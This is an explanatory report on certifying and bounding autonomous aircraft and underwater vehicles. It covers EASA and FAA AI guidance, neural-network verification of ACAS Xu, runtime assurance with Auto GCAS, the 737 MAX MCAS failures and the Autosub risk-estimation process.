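AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA's second AI proposal would come in 2026. In late July 2026, EASA's consultation list showed only two numbered proposals from that year, one on aerodromes and one on environmental standards. In September, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) still described the second AI proposal as forthcoming. Comments on the first proposal had closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses.

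EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to level 3, including operations where the human user may be "either remotely present, or not present" (EASA, 2026). It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In the second stage of learning assurance, reviewers of such a system may have no fixed set of labelled examples to inspect, so they have to judge the simulator in which it practised and the reward it learned to maximise. Issue 03 is exploratory guidance, and approving a level 3 system under it would require further rulemaking.

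Applicants do not have to wait for the final rules, because EASA can apply the concept paper to individual projects. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first uses to be runway-overrun warnings, followed by traffic detection. Both leave the flying to the crew. Ryan reported a similar emphasis among the finalists in a 2026 EASA competition. One finalist, a cockpit assistant from Kairós Aeroespacial, compares options for the crew, and the company stresses that the pilot still decides.

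### The FAA and the joint industry standard

In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA plans to work within its existing approval process, start with low-risk uses and rely on industry standards where it can. It separates learned AI, which stays fixed once training ends, from learning AI, which continues to change in service. Learned AI can go through something like normal approval, because the system that flies is the one the FAA evaluated. With learning AI, the evidence from that evaluation goes out of date as the system changes. The FAA also warns against treating AI as a person, since responsibility has to rest with the people and companies that build and use it.

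EASA is writing general AI rules first, partly because the AI Act requires it, while the FAA expects to learn from individual projects. Their work still overlaps. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the FAA was in the group that helped EASA develop NPA 2025-07, along with Boeing, Thales and Amazon. Both regulators have also followed the work on a joint SAE International and EUROCAE standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which would do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for conventional software.

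In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) presented the seventh draft of their standard, which was then going through ballots and open consultation. The first issue would apply to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems, but only to supervised learning in models that do not change in service. It would not cover information security or human factors. On aircraft, it would apply only up to assurance level C, where the worst possible failure is classed as "major".

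The limit at level C is sensible because a manufacturer can still use test hours to support a claim about major failures. At levels A and B, approval depends much more on evidence about the design, which a neural network lacks.

### A worked example: ACAS Xu

Mathematical proof could supply some of that evidence. The best-known attempt concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The system uses the distance and direction of another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time until the two are no longer safely separated in height, and its previous advice. It recommends one of five actions: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

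Engineers originally stored the advice in a lookup table. An optimisation program had computed it by weighing the risk of collision against nuisance alerts, so these rules were not written by hand either. But the table was finite, so engineers could check its entries one by one. However, it needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which worried people who knew the limits of certified aircraft computers.

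Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table, one for each combination of five previous recommendations and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 nodes in six hidden layers. Together they take up less than 3 megabytes. Because a network's output is continuous, it can sometimes do better than the table, which jumps from one entry to the next. But a network also has infinitely many possible inputs. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can rule out a bad answer for an input that wasn't tested.

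*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that searches all of those inputs at once. The networks' nodes use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network of such nodes is made of straight-line pieces, and on each piece the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear equations and inequalities, can check whether a bad output is possible.

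A toy network with one input, x, and two ReLU nodes shows the principle. It computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Two cases are enough to prove that its output never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many values of x between −1 and 1. If x is zero or positive, the second node gives zero and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first node gives zero and the output is −x, which is also at most 1.

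With 300 nodes, there are up to 2^300 combinations of active and inactive nodes, a number with 91 digits. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) attributes the limits of earlier methods to this exponential growth. Reluplex delays splitting a node into two cases, active and inactive. It temporarily allows the node's input and output to be inconsistent, adjusts the numbers to repair the inconsistency, and splits the node only after five repairs have failed to settle it. Each split also narrows the possible values of other nodes. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the nodes settled the rest.

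For each property, the program searched for an input that violated it. Finding one disproved the property, and exhausting the search proved it. The results for ten properties were mixed:

| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A distant, much slower intruder never gives "clear of conflict" a bad score | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never scores worst | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
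| 3 and 4. With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent in a particular region | Each proved for 1 network | 5 to 50 hours each |
| 7. With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer | Ran out of time |
| 8. With large vertical separation, "weak left" is followed only by "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for 1 network | 11 hours |

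The searches that finished took about ten days of computing in total. In a test of eight easier problems with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all of them and the best of five other solvers solved three.

The proofs cover every input in a region, but the regions can be small. Property 3 applies when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the aircraft. Each aircraft must also be travelling at 960 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second, too late for a turn to help. The proof is a good check that the network has not learned something absurd, but it does not show that the system prevents collisions.

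Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to an input could alter the network's advice. For three of the five points they chose, no change of up to 0.1 in the scaled inputs could alter it, but for the other two, some changes of 0.05 or less did. A stronger guarantee, covering the whole input space at once, was feasible only for small networks.

### What the proof left out

The Reluplex proofs do not cover sensor errors. If a radar reports an intruder at twice its true distance, the network can respond exactly as proved and still steer the aircraft into a collision. The proved properties also concern one recommendation at a time. Katz and colleagues left it to later work to determine whether an aircraft that follows every recommendation avoids the intruder.

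Rounding is a subtler problem. Reluplex is sound with exact arithmetic, but that was too slow, so the program used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when necessary. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this raised confidence in the result but did not guarantee that it was correct. The aircraft's computer also rounds, so the network in flight differs slightly from the one in the proof.

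Requirements can also be wrong. Property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks, and the researchers then judged the networks' behaviour acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous recommendation, so they may direct a turning aircraft to keep turning even though the intruder is far away. That may be fine, but the researchers set aside the requirement rather than change the networks, and a team under pressure to deliver could excuse a real fault with the same reasoning. The failure of property 8 was a real error, a disagreement with the original table that simulations had also exposed. The researchers planned to correct it by retraining, which changes the weights, so earlier proofs for that network would have to be run again.

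### How far verification reaches now

Verification has since become much faster. Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove property 1. VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verification tools, has set questions about the same ACAS Xu networks with a limit of about two minutes each, and the leading tools answer nearly all of them. The competition has also included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, some 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts Reluplex to convolutional networks, a type common in image processing.

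Network size is therefore a smaller obstacle than it was, though verification is still NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Specifying what to prove is harder. ACAS Xu has five numerical inputs with a physical meaning, so an engineer can write "intruder directly ahead" as a range of angles, but nobody can write a formula for every image that contains a runway. For cameras, researchers usually prove something narrower, for example that slightly changing the brightness of the pixels in one particular image will not change the answer. Such a proof doesn't cover a runway under snow unless someone supplies an image of it. Proof is most useful for small learned controllers with few inputs, while confidence in perception systems still depends mainly on their data.

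### Does the burden delay safer aircraft?

Slow approval can lead to deaths if it keeps a useful safety system out of the cockpit, and manufacturers have good reason to press this point. EASA accepts part of the argument, noting that some AI applications improve safety in ways that conventional methods could not. Updates add to the work of approval, because a learned component improves through retraining and each retraining can require the evidence to be reviewed again. Thales (2026), which makes avionics, wants industry and regulators to develop incremental qualification, so that a supplier would not have to start over with each update. It also wants them to develop a standard way to qualify AI tools used in engineering.

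EASA says that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations", but the work should be proportionate to the risk. AIN reported that the 2025 proposal allows controlled experiments in lower-risk areas. In Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation*, Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, argued for rules that protect safety while supporting innovation and competitiveness.

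The objection is strongest for advisory systems. If a runway-overrun warning fails to sound, the crew is no worse off than without it, provided they have not come to depend on it. False alarms carry a risk, since a needless go-around uses fuel and adds to the crew's workload, but testing can measure how often they occur. A long delay is hard to defend for such systems, and EASA's proportionality should mean a noticeably lighter approval process.

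The objection is weaker for software that controls the aircraft, because showing that a new system is safer requires much the same evidence of reliability as the regulator needs. A learned system can also have a conventional alternative. In ACAS Xu, the networks' main advantage over the table was that they needed less memory. Where a conventional design works nearly as well, a learned one may not be worth the extra work of approval.

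## How is an autonomous controller kept within safe limits while it runs?

A conventional controller can serve as a backup for a learned one. In runtime assurance, a monitor switches control to a simpler, trusted controller when the main one nears a safety limit. Engineers then have to show that the monitor and the backup work, which is much easier than showing that a neural network never issues a dangerous command. The main controller can also be a complicated conventional program or a person.

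In May 2016, an automatic safety system took over from a human pilot, a student who had passed out in an F-16 over Arizona during a turn at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity). Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) recount in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

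### The four parts

| Part | Job | In an F-16 with Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Main controller | Does the work, with no guarantee of safety | The pilot |
| Monitor | Predicts whether the backup could still prevent an accident | Software that compares the predicted recovery path with a terrain map |
| Switching rule | Determines whose command reaches the controls | Takes over at the last moment, and hands back once the path is clear |
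| Backup | Keeps the vehicle safe, usually with worse performance | A roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up |

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the basic rule for switching between a main controller and a backup. A monitor predicts the state the vehicle would reach in one time step if it followed the main controller's command. If that state is safe, the monitor passes the command through unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the backup controller's command.

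A safety system also needs a rule for when to return control to the main controller. If the main controller resumes as soon as the danger recedes, it may steer back towards the danger, causing control to switch rapidly between the two. Auto GCAS avoids this by holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Other systems return control only after a person resets them.

### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

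According to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*, Seto and colleagues proposed the term "simplex architecture" for this arrangement in 1998. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described it as using "simplicity to control complexity". One of his examples was the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller used simpler control laws based on those of the older 747.

The standards body ASTM International turned the idea into a standard for uncrewed aircraft, F3269, in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), adds an input manager, which checks incoming data before the monitor or backup uses it. It also defines two boundaries. Crossing the inner one, the trigger threshold, activates the backup, and crossing the outer one means the whole arrangement has failed. The distance between them must be large enough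 to allow for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

Designers must also check that, at each operating point, at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one backup can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must build it or forbid operation there. The operating limits therefore depend on the backup as much as on the main controller.

Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor, switch and backup need the level of assurance that the main controller would otherwise have needed. If the main controller's failure could be catastrophic, all three must meet the strictest level. They can be short, conventional programs, so developers can follow DO-178C's chain from requirement to code to test. Developers can also retrain or replace the main controller without repeating that work, which addresses manufacturers' complaint about reviewing the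 evidence again after every update.

ASTM warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed main controller. A drone whose backup took over every few minutes would never finish a job, and each takeover is another chance for the backup to fail.

### What the guarantee requires

A vehicle that has not crashed may already be unable to avoid crashing. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour, which no brakes could stop in time. They therefore distinguish the states in which no accident has happened from a smaller safe set, the states from which the backup can prevent an accident indefinitely. For a car approaching a wall at speed v, with brakes that slow it at a constant rate a, the safe set contains every position at least v²/(2a) from the wall.

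A system that starts inside the safe set is guaranteed to stay inside it, provided that the switch to the backup happens before the system leaves. At every step, the monitor allows the main controller's command if it leads to another state in the set. Otherwise, the backup takes over. The backup cannot take the system out of the set, because the set consists of states from which the backup can keep the system safe. This argument does not depend on how the main controller works, so it holds whether that controller is a neural network, a faulty program or an unconscious pilot.

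It does depend on several other things:

- The designers have listed the dangers that matter.
- The monitor has accurate information about the vehicle and its surroundings.
- The model used for predictions matches the real vehicle, including its weight and the wind.
- The checks are frequent enough, and the switch is fast enough.
- The backup, and the engines and control surfaces it needs, are working.

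To keep the vehicle safe indefinitely, the manoeuvre must also end somewhere safe. A car or a small helicopter can stop, and a fixed-wing aircraft can circle at a safe height, but only until its fuel runs out.

Engineers disagree about how much they need to verify the backup. F3269 requires assurance for it. Hobbs and colleagues describe another approach, which allows an unverified backup as long as the monitor simulates each escape path the backup proposes and stores the last one that passed the simulation. If the backup then fails to find a new path, the vehicle follows the stored one. This could work for a drone among buildings, where no single manoeuvre is always safe, but it relies heavily on the simulation.

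Adding a monitor and a backup to a learned controller makes it easier to show that accidents will be very rare. Suppose the learned controller endangers an aircraft once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor or backup fails in one rescue in 10,000. A crash would then occur about once in 100 million hours. Showing a failure rate of one in 10,000 rescues takes about 30,000 rescues without a failure, which is feasible to test. But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are independent, and a wrong sensor reading can cause both at once.

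### When to pull up

Suppose that an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, and that its backup is a 5 g pull-up. The wings then produce lift of five times the aircraft's weight. Gravity cancels roughly one of those five, leaving four to bend the flight path upwards along an arc of radius

R = V² / (g(n − 1)) = 200² / (9.81 × 4) ≈ 1,020 m

where n is the number of g. Turning from 30 degrees down to level along this arc costs

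R(1 − cos 30°) ≈ 137 m

of height. Until the pull-up begins, the aircraft loses 100 metres every second. If it needs one second to roll level and build up to 5 g, a recovery takes about 237 metres in total.

| Height at which the system triggers | Lowest point above the ground | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | Hits the ground | None |
| 237 m | 0 m | 0 seconds |
| 300 m | 63 m | 0.6 seconds |
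| 387 m | 150 m | 1.5 seconds |
| 500 m | 263 m | 2.6 seconds |

Triggering at 500 metres is the safest choice if only crashes count. But if a pilot is flying low on purpose and would have pulled up at 350 metres, the system takes control of the jet from him unnecessarily. This is called a nuisance activation, and in combat it could expose him to enemy fire.

A 1995 study tested what pilots would tolerate by having them dive at the ground at various angles and speeds and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. Hobbs and colleagues report that this produced a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system steps in with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, an alert pilot would already have acted, so the activation is not a nuisance. In this example, the system should therefore trigger between 237 and 387 metres. Errors in the terrain map, the measured height and the predicted path must all fit within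 those 150 metres.

Auto GCAS keeps simulating its own recovery and triggers when the predicted path, with a safety buffer, would meet the terrain. A fixed trigger height would not work because the height lost in a recovery depends on the dive angle. At the same speed but in a 60-degree dive, the aircraft loses 173 metres during the one-second delay and another 510 during the pull-up.

### Limiting the approach to danger

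A full pull-up at the last moment is abrupt. Control barrier functions provide a more gradual way to keep a vehicle within its safe set. Designers choose a quantity h that is positive inside the set and zero at its edge, then require that

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The margin h may shrink, but the rate at which it shrinks has to fall in proportion to what is left. At the edge it may not shrink at all. If the condition always holds, the margin after t seconds is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

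For the diving aircraft, h could be its height above the minimum needed to recover. In a steady dive, h shrinks by 100 metres per second. If α is 0.5 per second, the condition allows that rate only while h is at least 200 metres. When h is 100 metres, the limit is 50 metres per second, so the aircraft must already be flattening its dive. At each moment, software selects the command closest to the main controller's that still meets the condition, so the correction starts small and grows.

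Gradual correction has to start earlier. In this dive, the filter begins to act 1/α seconds before the last possible moment. When α is 0.5, that is two seconds, which is too early under the pilots' 1.5-second limit. Raising α to 2 shortens this to half a second, but the filter then acts almost as abruptly as a switch. Gradual correction suits a delivery drone or a car with passengers better than a fighter.

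*Control Barrier Functions* (2019) compares barrier functions to Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system will settle where it should. Both are hard to find in practice. Height above the ground would not work as a barrier function, because an aircraft in a steep dive can be 100 metres up and already unable to recover. Disturbances such as gusts also weaken the guarantee that the system will stay within its safe set. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves that a disturbed system stays within a somewhat larger set than the intended one. Designers therefore need to leave a margin between the edge of the intended set and the real danger.

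### Why pilots accepted Auto GCAS

The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) gave it three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. It does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. A pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre, choose smaller safety buffers for low flying, or turn the system off.

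Each of these exceptions leaves some crashes unprevented, but the designers accepted the exceptions because pilots can turn off a system they dislike. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. If the system could prevent 98 percent of ground collisions but a tenth of pilots flew with it off, it would prevent only about 88 percent. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the system with lift doors, which should reopen at the slightest sign of an obstruction because a false alarm does so little harm.

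Pilots also knew what the system would do, because it always makes the same manoeuvre, which they learn in training. A computer could often find a better escape route, but a pilot could not predict it, and engineers would have many more manoeuvres to verify.

The U.S. Air Force reports that testing finished in 2010, after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. Applying the 3/T rule to pull-ups instead of hours suggests a failure rate of no more than about one in 560 pull-ups under the test conditions. That rate would be far too high for an airliner's flight controls, but this system acts only when a crash is otherwise almost certain.

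The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system (Auto GCAS) with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The laboratory does not date its count, so the total may now be higher. It also attributes 75 percent of F-16 fatalities to flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of such accidents. Rescues are easier to count here than in most safety systems because there is little doubt that, for example, an unconscious pilot heading for the ground would have crashed.

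Auto GCAS reached the F-35 in 2019. The US Navy took longer to adopt it, even though it acknowledged in budget documents that the system could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 accidents over two decades. In October 2024 an EA-18G, a related aircraft, hit terrain near Mount Rainier and killed its crew of two, as Aviation Week reported in *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides*. Aviation Week later reported that the Navy plans to begin fitting the system to both types. The Navy has also tested a similar system for its older Hornets, and *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) described it as ready for the fleet. In these cases, delay led to deaths that go uncounted under a strict demand for evidence.

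### Learned controllers in a fighter

The US Air Force had long barred machine learning from flying its aircraft because of the high risk and the lack of independent control. Engineers could add that control to the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. In December 2022 the aircraft flew with AI software from four teams in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A safety pilot was on board to take over if anything went wrong (DARPA, 2023).

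In 2023 the software flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the tests continued in 2024. According to the U.S. Air Force, the safety pilots could disengage the AI without relying on it, but never had to during the dogfights. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that engineers had also added fail-safes, and that the aircraft never violated the norms human pilots follow for safe flight.

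The X-62A flights showed that engineers could test a learned controller in a fast, dangerous task without first proving it safe. They are weaker evidence that the controller itself was safe, because there were few flights and expert safety pilots were watching for problems. An operational aircraft without a cockpit would have no safety pilot on board.

Later tests have given the software more to do. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight X-62A flights, with targeting information from an operational sensor on the aircraft. Even if all 27 succeeded, that would only rule out a failure rate above roughly one in nine.

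The Air Force has ordered uncrewed combat aircraft into production. It plans to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade and has chosen six companies to compete over the software that flies their missions, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. This competition makes a separate monitor more valuable, because the same monitor could keep each company's software within safe limits. A monitor would not catch every fault, however. In April 2026 a prototype crashed shortly after takeoff, and a review by the Air Force and the manufacturer blamed an autopilot miscalculation of weight and centre of gravity, which a monitor using the same figures would have repeated.

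### MCAS

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when an automatic function lacks such bounds. Its engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too large. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

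In October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crew countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 jumped to about 75 degrees while the other sensor showed about 15, and MCAS again pushed the nose down. The two crashes killed 346 people.

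Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, not catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe therefore did not stop Boeing from making MCAS rely on one sensor. During development, Boeing had also roughly quadrupled how far MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation. Pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS, so the crew of the Lion Air flight had to work out what was happening amid several conflicting warnings.

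MCAS and Auto GCAS both override the pilot, and both can fly an aircraft into the ground if they malfunction. The designers of Auto GCAS treated the system itself as a hazard. They made it deactivate when a supporting subsystem failed, limited it to one manoeuvre that ends once the danger has passed, and told pilots how it worked and how to stop it. MCAS had no comparable check on its input and could activate again after each pilot correction. The X-62A software had far more freedom than either system, but someone on board was ready to disconnect it.

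Boeing's redesign added most of the missing limits. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and switches itself off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once for each event, and the pilot can always overcome it with the control column. None of these changes required advanced technology. The original fault was that Boeing gave MCAS too much authority based on one measurement, and a simple, predictable program can have that fault as easily as a neural network.

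### Fences, lost-link routines and flight termination

Many uncrewed aircraft use simpler bounds, such as a geofence, which is a boundary the vehicle may not cross. As in the pull-up example, the software has to act before the vehicle reaches the boundary. A drone flying at 20 metres per second that can slow by 4 metres per second every second needs 50 metres to stop. Half a second of delay adds 10 metres and a navigation error might add 5, so the software must start braking 65 metres inside the fence.

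A lost-link routine is the set of actions a vehicle takes if it loses communication with its operator, such as climbing, returning to base, or circling and waiting. It makes an aircraft predictable to air traffic controllers when nobody can command it. But the routine is software that rarely runs, and it can fail. In 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link and flew into restricted airspace near Washington because a software fault kept it from following its routine.

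Flight termination deliberately ends the flight by cutting the engine, opening a parachute or, on a rocket, setting off explosives. Some rockets now carry computers that do this without waiting for an officer's command. Termination sacrifices the vehicle to protect people, and it protects them only if the area below is emptier than the places the vehicle might otherwise reach. It is therefore a poor option over a city, and it is not an option with passengers on board. An underwater robot that aborts its mission by heading for the surface can be lost if it is under ice.

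These bounds can also conflict. For example, a drone may be about to hit a hillside when the only way around it crosses a geofence. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most critical danger first, so the drone would cross the fence to avoid the hill. A single system that considers both limits could look for a manoeuvre that respects both, when one exists, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Avoiding the hill should usually take priority, but not if the fence keeps the drone out of an airliner's path.

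A vehicle can avoid every immediate danger and still be unable to finish its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most monitors check for collisions and similar hazards. It adds checks on whether a command leaves enough of the vehicle's budget to reach its remaining checkpoints while avoiding restricted areas. A drone, for example, may take a detour that is safe at the time but uses the fuel it needs to get home.

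### When the monitor has the wrong information

The mathematics of runtime assurance usually assumes that the monitor knows the vehicle's true state, but a real monitor has only measurements. In the dive example, suppose the system should trigger at 300 metres, but the altimeter reads 100 metres too high. The system will trigger at a true height of 200 metres, and the aircraft will hit the ground even if it carries out the recovery correctly. If the main controller is an autopilot using the same altimeter, the error may also have caused the dive to continue.

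The input manager in F3269 is meant to catch such errors. It rejects values outside a plausible range and compares measurements with one another and with known physical behaviour. A range check could have caught the 75-degree reading on the Ethiopian aircraft, since an airliner in normal flight never comes near that angle. The Lion Air sensor's values could be plausible on their own, so catching its error required a comparison with the second sensor. Because two sensors of the same type can fail together, for example by icing up, ASTM suggests that monitors may use different methods and inputs.

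Cameras make this problem worse. If a learned component fails to recognise a parked lorry and the monitor uses the same list of detected objects, the monitor will miss the lorry too. A radar that measures distance without recognising objects is a better check, although its picture is much cruder and it will stop the vehicle for harmless objects more often.

Designers can also give the monitor a range of possible states and require the backup to succeed from all of them. If the altimeter may be wrong by up to 100 metres either way, the system must activate at a reading of 337 metres or higher, so that the true height is never below 237 metres when it triggers. But if the altimeter reads 100 metres too low, a reading of 337 metres means a true height of 437 metres, which is above the 387-metre limit for nuisance activations. No trigger height can satisfy both requirements, so the designers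 need a better altimeter or must accept either some false alarms or some crashes.

A monitor that detects bad data still needs a rule for what to do next. Auto GCAS stops intervening, because there is normally a conscious pilot, and an unneeded manoeuvre based on data from a failed navigation unit could roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to take over, so its designers need a last resort that works without the failed sensor, such as a slow climb on basic instruments or a parachute.

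## Why do deep-sea operators limit what their robots may decide?

An underwater robot's usual last resort is to drop a weight and float to the surface, where a ship can pick it up. Until it surfaces, its operators can exchange very little information with it. Seawater absorbs radio and light within tens of metres, so a robot without a cable has to use sound to communicate over longer distances. Sound travels through the sea at about 1,500 metres per second. Radio waves in air travel 200,000 times faster, according to *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026). If the robot is 6 km away, a question takes four seconds to reach it and the answer another four.

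A robot cruising at 1.7 metres per second moves about 14 metres in those eight seconds. A pilot could not steer it around a rock but could still order it home. The low data rate is a bigger obstacle than the delay. Acoustic links typically carry between 1 and 10 kilobits per second, according to *Hierarchical Edge Computing in SAGSIN* (2026), and at 5 kilobits per second a one-megabyte photograph takes 27 minutes to send. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) gives rates of tens to hundreds of bits per second for ranges of tens or even hundreds of kilometres. At 100 bits per second, the same photograph takes 22 hours.

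Involving a person in a robot's decisions therefore works only when those decisions can wait and need little data. An operator who knows only a robot's position and battery level can approve its return, but cannot judge whether a shadow ahead of it is ice.

### Crewed, tethered and untethered vehicles

| Vehicle | What a failure puts at risk | What people can see live | How it comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
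| Crewed submersible | The people inside | Whatever the crew can see | The crew bring it up |
| Robot on a cable | Equipment | Full video | A pilot steers it, and the ship can haul in the cable |
| Untethered robot | Equipment and any data still on board | A position and a few measurements, sometimes nothing | It follows its own program |
| Hybrid on a thin optical fibre | Equipment | Full video until the fibre breaks | A pilot steers it, or its own program takes over |

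Operators accept far more risk when nobody is aboard a vessel. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI), an American research centre, lost its robot Nereus in one of the deepest parts of the Pacific in 2014. According to WHOI's *FAQ* (2014), it would not send the crewed submersible Deepsea Challenger in its place because no classification agency had certified that vessel, and WHOI's policy and insurers required certification for crewed submersibles. Nereus had been working at those depths even though its chief scientist called it "really a prototype".

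A cable solves the communication problem but restricts movement, especially under ice. According to a comparison published by UNOLS, which coordinates American research ships, a conventional tethered robot under a drifting ice pack can work only within about 500 metres of its ship, which has to move with the ice. The ice can also damage the cable, and such robots had no function for returning without it. Nereid Under Ice, a hybrid that WHOI was then developing, trails a light optical fibre and can work up to 20 km away. Beyond that distance, or wherever the fibre might snag, the robot has to operate on its own.

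### The loss of Autosub2

Autosub2 disappeared under the Fimbulisen ice shelf on 16 February 2005. In *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*, Griffiths and Trembanis place the vehicle beneath 250 metres of ice, about 15 km from the seaward edge.

Robots with faults that look just as serious have been recovered in open water. During an earlier trial off south-west England, Autosub2 ploughed a furrow in the seabed because of a broken altimeter, and became too heavy to rise even after dropping its emergency weight. The National Oceanography Centre's *Muddy Nose* recounts that the team located it by acoustic tracking. A faulty navigation sensor later sent its successor, Autosub3, the wrong way in the Celtic Sea, where it hit the bottom and became entangled in a discarded fishing net. A research ship fetched it a few weeks later, according to the National Oceanography Centre's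 *Loss and return of Autosub 3*, but no ship could have fetched it from under the Fimbulisen.

The board of inquiry did not have the wreck, so it could only estimate how likely each explanation was. Strutt reported that a loss of power and an abort command were equally likely. If an abort command was the cause, the vehicle's own emergency routine took it up into the ice.

The board estimated a 52 percent chance that the underlying cause was a fault introduced during manufacture or assembly, 25 percent that it was maintenance, 14 percent design error and 7 percent operations. It wanted particular attention paid to electrical connectors and wiring, and it called the absence of any formal procedure for assessing technical risk "a major management weakness". Griffiths and Trembanis highlight two of its recommendations, that the team should develop a risk management strategy and that it should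 analyse the vehicle's reliability before each future campaign.

### A probability that the owner can refuse

The National Oceanography Centre, which operated both vehicles, then built a decision process around the acceptable probability of losing a vehicle. The vehicle's owner first sets this limit for a campaign, taking into account what the vehicle costs to run and replace. The chief scientist lists the missions, with their distances and surroundings, and engineers estimate the probability of losing the vehicle on them. If the estimate is below the owner's limit, the campaign can go ahead. Otherwise, the team must reduce the risk or drop some missions.

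Brito and Griffiths, in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, began the estimate with 67 faults the vehicle had on 43 open-water missions, about one for every 32 km travelled. At that rate, a 120 km mission would have nearly four. Most faults are harmless in most places, so the engineers needed to know which ones would lead to the loss of the vehicle, and where.

No Autosub3 had ever been lost, so they asked people. *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss* describes the panel: ten specialists from the United States, Canada and Australia, none of them from the centre, ranging from graduate students to professors and military researchers. They took 63 of the faults one at a time and judged how likely each was to lead to loss in four environments. The centre's own experts assessed the other four faults, which came from later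 trials. Brito and Griffiths give the average judgements of eight panel members, which work out as follows:

| Environment | Average chance that a fault leads to loss | Lowest and highest average among the eight |
|---|---|---|
| Open water | 2% | 0.2% and 7% |
| Coastal water | 3% | 0.3% and 10% |
| Under sea ice | 11% | 2% and 28% |
| Under an ice shelf | 26% | 7% and 39% |

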